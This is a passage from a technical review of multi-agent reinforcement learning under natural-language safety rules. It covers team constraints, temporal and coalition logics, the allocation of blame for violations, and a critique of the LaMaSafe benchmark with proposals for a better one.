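| 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A better formula for the individual costs would not help. Let xᵢ be 1 if robot i is in the corridor and 0 if it is not, and let the total cost be

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

where no cost is negative. Any robot may be inside alone, so f₁(1), f₂(1) and f₃(1) must all be zero. The total is then also zero when all three are inside. Checking the robots in pairs fails for the same reason: every pair is allowed, so every pair must cost nothing, and three pairs that cost nothing add up to nothing.

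The last column works because each robot's description includes information about the others. Someone has to write a descriptor that counts the robots in the corridor, and the hand-written check then only compares that count with 2.

Sums work for team rules about totals. If a fleet may use 100 kilowatt-hours a day, adding up each robot's consumption gives the right number. But a rule that allows at most two robots in the corridor at once can't be enforced by counting the robots inside and setting a budget of 2 per step, because the budget limits only the average. A team with three robots inside half the time and one inside the other half would meet the budget while breaking the rule in half of all steps.

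In temporal logic, the rule for robots A, B and C is short:

G ¬(A_inside ∧ B_inside ∧ C_inside)

If a formula has to name each robot, a rule that at most two robots may be in a room at once needs a clause for every possible group of three, which is 120 clauses for ten robots. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (2018) introduces a logic in which a formula can refer directly to how many robots satisfy a condition. Earlier methods required people to give every robot its own task, which becomes tedious and error-prone in large teams.

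### What each robot can see

Even a correct team cost doesn't give the robots the information they need to obey the rule. Suppose robots A and B are inside a corridor that bends, and robot C, at one end, can see only A. Entering looks safe to C but would break the rule. All three robots could also arrive at different entrances, see an empty corridor and drive in at the same time.

Central training helps only partly because each robot acts on its own observation after training. C can learn that entering is risky when it sees one robot inside. It will then often wait when there is room and sometimes enter when there isn't.

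Engineers can avoid this by creating two electronic permits and allowing a robot to enter only while it holds one. Each robot then needs to know only whether it has a permit, so the team rule becomes an individual rule that it can check. This requires a reliable system for issuing permits. The decentralised and contract-based shields described earlier also divide a team rule into individual obligations, but they calculate the division from a model of the environment.

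### Who pays for a collision

A written rule against collisions doesn't specify which robot should change its behaviour when two collide. In the grid version of their benchmark, Wang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to the agents involved, regardless of which one caused the collision. A parked robot therefore receives the same cost as the one that drove into it, and may learn to avoid parking.

#### Charging by influence

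Penalising all agents equally can also stop a team from making progress. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots pushing a shared load towards an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards, but an equal penalty discourages all three from continuing what they were doing, and they can become deadlocked.

Their method, SafeDiSTL, calculates how much a small change in each robot's action would change the robustness of the whole run. If zᵢ is the size of that effect for robot i, there are N robots, and the team's violation has just grown by Δc, robot i is charged

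N × Δc × zᵢ / (z₁ + … + z_N)

If the load's overlap with the obstacle grows by 0.3 and the three agents' effects are 6, 3 and 1, their individual costs are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. These average 0.3, so the method changes how the cost is divided among the agents but not the team's cost. The multiplier still responds to the original team cost.

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's teams delivered the load without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of runs, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO with a multiplier. With three obstacles, the rates fell to 3.5% and 2.2%. In another test, which resembled the corridor rule, six agents controlled traffic entering a central area with a limit of about 8,800 vehicles. SafeDiSTL almost eliminated overloading and kept 71.4% of the traffic flow that unconstrained agents achieved. Two other constrained methods controlled overloading about as well but kept less than half the flow.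 These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the charges, because SafeDiSTL penalised only new worst violations while the other methods used a cost at every step.

The formula also doesn't account for the direction of a robot's influence. A robot holding the load away from the obstacle may have as much influence as one pushing it closer, and would then receive the same penalty. Zheng and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

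#### Charging whoever can yield most cheaply

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, consider two delivery robots approaching a narrow corridor, one of them with an urgent package. Either could give way, but the delay costs more if the loaded robot waits. Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier λ for the shared constraint and gives agent i a penalty weight of

μᵢ = N λ ρᵢ

where the shares ρᵢ add up to 1. To choose the shares, LiRA repeatedly runs short trial periods of training and moves towards shares that increase the agents' total reward.

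In one task, three buildings shared a limit on electricity demand. LiRA gave the two overcooled buildings larger shares (0.395 and 0.387, compared with 0.218 for the third) because using less cooling also made them more comfortable. Averaged over three training runs, the comfort score improved from −16,870 with equal shares to −14,510, while excess demand hardly changed. On a driving task, safety events fell from 1.02 to 0.89 per thousand steps, but results varied so much between runs that the drop could easily be due to chance.

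Each agent's share under LiRA stays the same in every situation, so a robot that usually travels empty would keep its large share even when it carries an urgent package. The costs in these experiments were given as numbers, not derived from constraints written in natural language.

#### Charging whoever was at fault

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines an agent as responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation. If nothing blocks anyone's view, at least one of two colliding cars must be responsible. If something does, it may be unclear who is responsible. In one example, a yellow car hits a blue car after reasonably assuming that a red car would respond properly to anything in front of it. The red car did not, but it was not in the collision.

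Responsibility can also change during an encounter. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) analyses a crash in which one car turned into a road in front of another. At first the turning car had the greater duty to avoid a collision, but the duties became more equal as it entered the lane. The paper finds the other car ultimately culpable because it kept accelerating. Two cars can also differ on when the blame began because of communication delays, as *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes.

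Penalizing the agent at fault suits a rule such as "give way to loaded robots", which specifies who should act. It is less useful for "at most two in the corridor", because the robot that seems most at fault, the last to enter, may have had no way of knowing that two others were inside.

### Limits for a team or for each member

A designer can also set one limit for the whole team instead of a separate limit for each agent. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) compares the two using hand-written numeric costs, not sentences. With individual limits, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its future costs from local information. With a team limit, there is one multiplier, and future costs are estimated from every agent's observations and actions. The team estimate draws on more information but becomes harder to make as the team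 grows.

Both versions of the E2C method also reward agents for reaching unfamiliar observations. Without this reward, constraints can discourage exploration so strongly that agents stand still to avoid collisions, as some did in these experiments.

In the main test, 6 to 10 rovers had to observe points of interest in groups of three or four without colliding. Both versions of E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO and incurred about half the safety cost. The claim that E2C reduces unsafe behaviour by up to 50% is based on this result. The reduction appeared with both individual and team limits, so it is not evidence that team limits are safer.

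Team limits led to higher rewards as the number of rovers grew. In two smaller games with an opponent, the versions did not differ significantly. The advantage may come partly from flexibility, because Aydeniz and colleagues set each individual limit by dividing the team limit equally. With a team limit of 12 and three agents, each would be allowed 4. If their costs were 8, 2 and 1, the team would be within its limit, but the first agent would be at twice its individual limit.

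In these navigation tasks, the cost counted collisions, which a program can attribute to the robots involved. A rule like the corridor rule, which no agent or pair can break alone, would be a harder test of individual limits.

### What a coalition can ensure

The formulas so far describe what happens. Strategic temporal logic describes what a group of agents, called a coalition, can bring about. In its best-known version, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL),

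⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p

means that the agents in coalition A have a strategy that keeps p true for ever, whatever everyone else does.

Take the rule "The empty robot must give way to the loaded robot at the junction." Blue is empty and orange is loaded. As a plain temporal formula, the rule might be

G(orange_near → ¬blue_in_junction)

or, in words, blue is never in the junction while orange is near it. The corresponding coalition formula is

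⟨⟨Blue⟩⟩ G(orange_near → ¬blue_in_junction)

The two formulas differ by one symbol, but the plain formula is true or false of a particular run, while the coalition formula is true or false of a starting situation.

| Starting situation and what happens | Plain formula | Coalition formula |
|---|---|---|
| Blue is outside the junction and waits for orange | True | True |
| Blue is outside and could wait, but drives in front of orange | False | True |
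| Blue is stuck in the junction, and orange happens to turn back in time | True | False |
| Blue is stuck in the junction, and orange keeps coming | False | False |

In the second row, blue could have obeyed the rule but broke it. The coalition formula is still true there, so a cost function or monitor needs the plain formula. In the third row, the robots kept the rule only because orange turned back. An engineer checking a warehouse design would want the coalition formula to expose that dependence. Replacing ⟨⟨Blue⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨Blue, Orange⟩⟩ makes the coalition formula true in all four rows, since orange can always choose to stay away.

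The same idea helps assign responsibility for violations. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) examines whether each vehicle could have prevented a violation regardless of what the others did. In one scenario, a vehicle could have stopped for a pedestrian whatever a second vehicle did, so it receives a responsibility score of 1 and the second vehicle receives 0. In another, two vehicles share responsibility because they needed to cooperate to avoid colliding.

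This test is less informative for the corridor. With three robots outside, any one of them can guarantee that the team keeps the rule by staying out, so each could have prevented a violation. With four robots, the guarantee takes a coalition of two, because the other two may both enter. Someone still has to decide which robots stay out, since the logic only determines how many must.

### When every pair is safe but the group is not

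Suppose the rule for air taxis is "Stay at least 1,500 feet apart." It is pairwise, so a translator might reasonably check each pair separately. But an air taxi in forward flight cannot stop. If taxi 1 must turn left to avoid taxi 2 and right to avoid taxi 3, each pair has a safe manoeuvre and the three together have none. With apart₁₂ meaning that taxis 1 and 2 are far enough apart, all three of these formulas can be true:

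⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G apart₁₂

⟨⟨1, 3⟩⟩ G apart₁₃

⟨⟨2, 3⟩⟩ G apart₂₃

while this one is false:

⟨⟨1, 2, 3⟩⟩ G(apart₁₂ ∧ apart₁₃ ∧ apart₂₃)

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) study this problem using numeric distance limits. They calculate the states from which a pair of agents can stay safe, and show a case in which three taxis start in states that are safe for every pair but still come too close to each other. Calculating the safe states for a whole group is usually impractical.

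The solution has three layers. During training, agents learn from a penalty to avoid having more than one neighbour within a range where avoidance manoeuvres could conflict. When several neighbours are close anyway, the system picks the most urgent pair, and a safety filter based on control barrier functions keeps that pair apart.

The method was tested on simulated air taxi traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The near-collision rate is the percentage of recorded moments when taxis were too close together.

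| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 taxis merging | No safety measures | 676 s | 0.055% |
| 8 taxis merging | Safety filter only | 618 s | 0.042% |
| 8 taxis merging | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| 16 taxis at a crossing | No safety measures | 987 s | 0.058% |
| 16 taxis at a crossing | Safety filter only | 781 s | 0.129% |
| 16 taxis at a crossing | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

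The full method was fastest in both scenarios, probably because taxis that avoid crowding need fewer detours. Its safety benefit was clear when taxis merged but negligible at the crossing. In a test with three real drones, drones using the full method finished in 13 seconds. Those trained without the filter took 25 seconds because one missed a waypoint and had to go round again.

Choi and colleagues guarantee safety only for pairs of agents, and only in two dimensions. Even a perfect translation of the natural-language rule would not extend this guarantee, because the difficulty is finding actions that satisfy all the distance limits at once.

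### One sentence, several readings

Agents under a joint constraint must also agree on what it means. Suppose the rule is "The robot closer to the junction goes first." A blue robot is 4 metres away, moving at 1 metre per second, and an orange robot is 6 metres away, moving at 2 metres per second. If blue compares distances and orange compares arrival times, both go, although each obeys the rule as it was programmed to interpret it. If blue compares arrival times and orange compares distances, both wait. SMALL avoids this mismatch by giving every agent the same condensed rule, but a warehouse with robots from two manufacturers might not avoid it.

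Group words such as "every" create another ambiguity, which Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, include in their tests. One of their examples is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." Each rover may be able to stay safe alone, or the rovers may be able to stay safe only by cooperating. With safeᵢ meaning that rover i is outside every hazardous area, the readings for two rovers are

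Separately: ⟨⟨Rover1⟩⟩ G safe₁ ∧ ⟨⟨Rover2⟩⟩ G safe₂

Together: ⟨⟨Rover1, Rover2⟩⟩ G(safe₁ ∧ safe₂)

If the first formula is true, the second must be too, because the rovers can combine their individual strategies. The second can be true without the first, for example on a narrow ledge where either rover could push the other off, so they are safe only if both cooperate. When it is unclear which formula the author meant, proving the first covers both readings.

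#### Testing the translators

Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences for a study by Aruta and colleagues, each with its correct formula or formulas, and three annotators reviewed them. Some sentences omit phrases, as in "and the rover can too", while others have unusual word order or ambiguous group words. The researchers used 765 sentences for training and 218 for testing. They compared two OpenAI models, which received seven worked examples, with four small models that they fine-tuned.

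| Model | All test sentences | One correct reading (187) | More than one reading (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.6% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 88% | 58% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 84.4% | 88% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 87% | 49% |
| Qwen-3B, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 88% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 76.6% | 85% | 27% |

An answer counted as correct only if it gave every valid reading. On sentences with one reading, all six models scored between 85% and 88%. About two thirds of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mistral-7B, the best and worst overall, comes from the 31 ambiguous sentences. The most common mistake on these was to return only one reading or merge the two into one formula. Every model did much worse on the ambiguous sentences, but there are so few that the ranking on them is uncertain.

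Before fine-tuning, the small models often wrote invalid formulas, such as ones that borrowed symbols from other logics. Qwen-Coder-7B scored 46.3% without fine-tuning when given the same worked examples. The remaining errors included assigning an ability to the wrong coalition and failing to carry an omitted goal over to a second agent. A formula with the wrong coalition can look almost identical to the correct one but describe a system that is safe only if a different robot cooperates.

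These scores depend on a language model's judgement, because Aruta and colleagues had no shared model of each environment for testing whether formulas were equivalent. They compared six candidate judges with human experts on 598 translations. Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts matched the experts' most often, 81.8% of the time, so they used it for the main results. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched only 56.9% of the time, mostly because it rejected harmless changes to the names of propositions. GPT-5.4 scored its own translations at 63.4%, while Llama scored them at 85.6%.

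The published examples describe what agents "can guarantee" or have "a strategy" to do, whereas safety rules usually state what agents must do. A translator trained on such examples might turn "Blue must give way" into a formula about whether blue can give way. A monitor using that formula would not raise an alarm when blue drove straight into the junction.

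## What the compliance benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence that teams of agents can learn to follow written rules comes from LaMaSafe, the benchmark Wang and colleagues built to test SMALL. Like its single-agent predecessor HAZARD-WORLD, it gives a one-sentence rule at the start of each episode, and a hand-written program counts violations. A low count could mean that the agents acted on the rule they were given, or only that they learned one behavior that satisfies every rule in the benchmark.

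### Three environments

The 2024 preprint introduced two environments, Grid and Goal. The AAAI version added Highway.

| | Grid | Goal | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find coloured balls on a board | Steer robots to targets | Drive on a multi-lane motorway |
| Agents | Two | Two or four | Five learning vehicles among five others |
| Steps per episode | Up to 300 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Reward | Up to 3 for each ball | Higher when closer to the target | Each step, 0.2 for not crashing and up to 0.8 for speed |
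| Cost | 1 for each step on forbidden terrain or in a collision | 1 for each step too close to a hazard or another robot | 5 for a collision, 1 for breaking the rule |

In Grid, each agent has its own ball, and finding it at step t earns

3 × max(0.1, 1 − t/300)

so two agents can earn at most 6 points between them. The Random layout scatters lava, water and grass over the board. The One-Path layout fills an 8-by-8 board with lava, apart from a single winding path.

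Goal has three kinds of robot (Point, Car and Ant) and two kinds of obstacle, blue circles called hazards and green cubes called vases. In the AAAI version, Wang and colleagues define the reward at each step as minus the squared distance to the target. No team could score above zero with that reward, but SMALL's Ant robots scored 11.6, so the experiments must have used a different one, perhaps for progress towards the target.

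In Highway, a team that drives at 30 metres per second without crashing earns 5 × 50 × 1 = 250 points. At 20 metres per second it earns only 50, so four fifths of the available reward is for speed. This gives the agents a good reason to break lane rules, which makes Highway a more realistic test than the other two. But Highway counts collisions and rule violations in the same total, so a cost of 10 could mean two crashes or ten steps in the wrong lane. A safety benchmark should report these separately.

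Costs also add up over time, so a robot that takes 20 steps to cross one hazard has the same cost as a robot that touches 20 hazards for one step each. HAPPO doesn't penalize violations, but its cost of 22.4 in the Ant task means that its robots were in violation for only 1% of their steps if the figure is a sum over the two robots, or 2% if it is an average.

### One rule in many wordings

The preprint's appendix lists 83 sentences for Grid and 86 for Goal. All the Grid sentences state the same rule, that agents may walk on lava and grass but must avoid water and each other. A typical one begins "Lava and grass are fine, but water is off-limits." The Grid list combines only 41 statements about terrain with 13 warnings about collisions, and six entries repeat earlier ones word for word.

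In Grid, each of the three terrains can be allowed or forbidden, and so can collisions, which makes 16 possible combinations. The 83 sentences in the list cover only one of them. An agent that ignored the sentence it was given and always avoided water and other robots would obey all 83.

The check for Goal treats all 86 sentences as "avoid blue circles and each other". The first 50 mean roughly that, but they are not equivalent. For example, a robot may pass close to a circle under "Ensure no physical interaction with blue circular objects" but not under "Keep a safe buffer zone around blue circles". None of the 86 mentions the green cubes, so a system never has to tell whether a sentence is about the cubes or the circles.

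The last 36 are figurative. Someone who knows that the hazards look like blue pools might decode "Do not walk where the sky sleeps", but "The robots must not chase after fallen stars" gives no usable clue. The best strategy for such a sentence is to assume it forbids the usual hazard. A careful interpreter would ask what it meant, but the benchmark cannot reward asking.

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues conclude that SMALL understands descriptions it has never encountered. Neither version describes a held-out set of test sentences. The sentences used to fine-tune the encoder were supposed to differ from those used to train the agents, but all three sentences in the preprint's example fine-tuning triplet also appear in the first two entries of the Goal list.

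#### A puzzle in the One-Path layout

One-Path is difficult only when the rule forbids lava, because the agents must then follow the winding path. Every sentence on the list permits lava, which lets the agents walk straight to their balls. The board has no water, so collisions are the only possible violation.

Yet SMALL's agents had far fewer violations than the baselines on this layout. The experiments probably included sentences forbidding lava that are missing from the appendix, since the preprint's main text gives "do not pass through the lava area" as an example. Collision penalties are a less likely explanation because the Grid descriptions never mention other agents. If the experiments did include lava sentences, they tested more rules than the appendix lists, but readers cannot tell how many or whether SMALL handled some better than others.

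The AAAI version does not resolve this because it does not include sentence lists. Its results for the Ant task match the preprint's, so that experiment probably used the original Goal sentences. The published record does not show which sentences the agents received in the other tasks, including the new motorway tasks.

### The check is also a translation

The ground-truth cost depends on how a programmer interprets the rule, even when the rule is simple. The preprint's Grid check counts a collision when two agents occupy the same cell, so it doesn't count agents that pass through each other to swap cells. In Goal, a robot breaks the rule when its edge comes within a metre of the centre of a blue circle. The preprint gives the floor's size as 4 by 4. If those are metres, the forbidden zone around a single hazard can cover a fifth of the floor.

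The preprint also describes the Goal cost in two ways. The main text counts only contact with hazards, but the appendix adds a cost for collisions between robots. Readers therefore cannot be sure whether the published costs include collisions.

Traffic rules leave much more to decide. Highway uses four rules from the Highway Code.

| Rule | Main requirement | What the programmer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
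| 264 | Keep left unless overtaking | When overtaking begins and ends |
| 265 | Vehicles with trailers, and many lorries and buses, must stay out of the right-hand lane where there are three or more lanes | Which vehicles in the simulation belong to these classes |
| 267 | Overtake only on the right, and only when safe and legal | How much space is safe, and whether mirrors and signals matter |
| 268 | Do not overtake on the left or weave between lanes | What counts as weaving, and when traffic is congested enough for the exception |

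The AAAI version prints neither the code for these checks nor the sentences that the agents received, so it is unclear what the Rule 265 task measures. The rule bans vehicles such as large lorries and cars towing trailers from the right-hand lane, but Wang and colleagues do not mention any lorries or trailers. If all five learning vehicles are ordinary cars, none of them can break the rule, and any cost in that task must come from collisions. If the check instead bans every car from that lane, it enforces a different rule from the one in the Highway Code.

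The exception in rule 268, which lets drivers in congestion pass vehicles in the lane to their right, creates a similar problem. A check that omits the exception would penalise agents for reading the rule correctly. But if ten vehicles never form a queue, even a correct check would not test whether the agents understood the exception.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) analyses all 307 rules of the Highway Code and codes them by hand in a Prolog program with 313 rules. Single rules often needed several implementations, and some rules repeated others in different words. The analysis also found an unwritten hierarchy, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. A benchmark that turns each numbered rule into one isolated check will probably leave out some of these complications.

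Publishing the checks would at least let readers object to them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) publishes its checks for three parts of the Highway Code. For rule 125, on adapting speed to conditions, it uses the lowest of four speed thresholds, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility. The paper presents this formula as its own numerical interpretation of the rule.

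### Suites that use numbers instead of sentences

Other benchmarks for safe multi-agent learning do not use language. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides tasks in which agents incur costs for entering hazards, knocking over vases, hitting pillars or moving too fast. It compares 16 algorithms across 54 environments. In many of the multi-agent tasks, the agents control different parts of a single robot.

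The suite also has tasks with two separate robots and two goals. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a robot's cost as 1 when it enters a hazardous area and 0 otherwise. These tasks are very close to LaMaSafe-Goal without the natural-language constraints.

In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Gu and colleagues place robots among walls and moving obstacles. One task has a corridor 9 metres wide. The cost is 1 when the robot falls over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall, which leaves a safe strip 5.4 metres wide. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two companion suites, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite and Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym.

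Researchers still rely on numeric limits. In October 2026, *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* tested Ant robots with a speed threshold of 2.522 when two agents shared the body and 2.418 when four did. People would not normally state a safety rule this way, but numeric tests isolate the learning algorithm. An algorithm that cannot keep within a given limit will not do better when a language model has to supply the limit.

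These tests also show why a low cost can be misleading. The Ant robots had no violations after 100,000 interactions because they could barely walk, and their cost rose later as they learned to use the speed the limit allowed. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting safe success, which counts a run only if the team completes the task and satisfies the constraint.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LaMaSafe mostly covers local and pairwise rules, and they propose adding team formations, shared resource limits and norms for traffic flow. Zheng and colleagues already test team constraints in their load-carrying and traffic tasks, and in a navigation task where agents must stay connected. In the navigation task, SafeDiSTL improved safe success by 11.1% over other constrained methods. Their agents receive costs calculated from formulas, so the tasks can't test language constraints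 until someone writes the rules as sentences.

The hand-written descriptor, which Wang and colleagues call brittle, limits the benchmark as well as SMALL, because LaMaSafe supplies text observations to every method.

### Generating situations that test a rule

Agents can appear to follow a rule perfectly when the situation it covers never arises, as with the recorded cars that never passed a stop sign. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create the missing situations. In its specifications, one vehicle is the attacker, which causes the danger, and another is the ego vehicle, which represents the driving system under test.

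In one scenario, the attacker is the car in front. It must brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared for one second, so that the ego vehicle would hit it by carrying on unchanged. The ego vehicle is allowed to react 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable, and from then on it must stay behind the attacker without touching it. A program makes small changes to existing traffic until both vehicles meet these conditions.

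Each clause specifies the only vehicle that can be moved to satisfy it. Otherwise, the program could protect the ego vehicle by moving the attacker out of the way, which would ruin the test. When Zeng and colleagues removed this restriction, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%. The program also plans the attack before the response, because when the attack is planned around a known response, the attacker tends to chase the ego vehicle.

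A language model can draft the specification from an ordinary description. A checker then rejects drafts that contain mistakes, such as a clause that lets the ego vehicle react before it could have noticed the danger, and sends them back for repair. Six language models produced valid scenarios in 152 of 698 attempts. The method yielded at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types that the public data could represent.

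A low success rate is tolerable if the system can detect its failures. The program's own monitor accepted 204 scenarios when specifications were prepared in advance, and independent checks confirmed 203. These checks also require that the ego vehicle can avoid the collision, so a driving system that crashes has made a mistake. The driving system Flow Planner failed in 17% of scenarios generated from the nuScenes driving dataset, compared with 2% of the unedited versions.

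Zeng and colleagues count at-fault collisions and leaving the road as failures. They do not test compliance with traffic rules, but their method could be adapted to do so. To test the duty to make room in rule 264, a designer could specify a stopped vehicle on the hard shoulder, a free lane to the right, and enough time to move over. The existing recordings have no parked attackers, so the stopped vehicle would have to come from another source. The published tests also use one ego vehicle per scenario, and testing a rule that binds several agents would require several ego vehicles.

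### A more informative test

With modest changes, LaMaSafe-Grid could test language much more thoroughly. The design below keeps its terrains and robots but changes the rules, situations and scoring.

#### Unseen rules

A benchmark designer should hold out whole rules from training, as well as new wordings of familiar rules. Agents might train on rules that each forbid only lava, water or grass, then be tested on rules that forbid two of them. A harder test would include a kind of rule missing from training, such as "Only one robot may stand on grass at a time", which no robot can check from its own position alone.

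The writers should not see the code that scores their sentences. The crowdsourcing procedure that Yang and colleagues used for HAZARD-WORLD would work. The test also needs a control group of agents that train on the same ground-truth costs but never see the sentences. If the control agents comply as often as the others, agents did not need to read the rules to obey them.

#### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one detail that changes the correct behaviour. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) includes two nearly identical descriptions of a car turning left, one in which an oncoming vehicle speeds up to pass first and one in which it stops.

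In a safety rule, the detail could be an exception. Suppose a robot can reach its ball by crossing water or by taking a dry path where another robot may be parked.

| Rule | Dry path clear | Dry path blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay out of the water." | Take the dry path | Wait |
| "Stay out of the water unless another robot is blocking the dry path." | Take the dry path | Cross the water |

An agent that never enters water gets three of the four cases right, so the benchmark should give credit only when an agent gets all four right. The agent also needs a reason to use the exception. In LaMaSafe-Grid, waiting 20 steps reduces the value of a ball by only 0.2 points, so the parked robot should stay in place until the episode ends.

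#### Conflicting rules

The rules "Stay out of the water" and "Never block another robot" conflict when a robot is standing on a path one cell wide, another robot needs to pass, and the only free cell is water. The instructions should state which rule takes priority, and a second version should reverse the order. The robot should stay put when the water rule takes priority and step into the water when the blocking rule does.

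A test in which two rules conflict and one has stated priority would expose weaknesses in both approaches. A system that adds up predicted costs will favour the rule with the larger predicted cost unless it takes the stated priority into account. A shield that enforces both rules equally will have no permitted action left. In a third version of the test, with no stated priority, neither action is clearly correct, so the benchmark should record whether the system reports the conflict to a person.

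#### Separate scores for translation and compliance

Before any agent trains, the translator should label a library of recorded runs as obeying or breaking each rule. The library needs clear violations, near misses and harmless behaviour that resembles a violation. A formula and a cost predictor can both label the same runs, so this would let designers compare the two approaches directly. Several people should supply the reference labels. Where they disagree about a run, the designer should record the rule's wording as ambiguous instead of picking one label.

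The second score would come from training three groups of agents that differ only in their costs. In this invented example, the reference check counts violations per 1,000 steps.

| Cost during training | Violations |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| From the system's translation | 12 |
| From the reference check | 5 |

The translation accounts for 7 of the 12 violations, because agents with the reference cost have only 5. Those 5 remain even with a correct cost, so a better language model would not remove them. To test a shield instead of a cost, the second group would act under the translated formula and the third under the reference formula.

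After training, the designer should add runs from the trained agents to the library and score the translator again, because its accuracy can change when the agents' behaviour changes.
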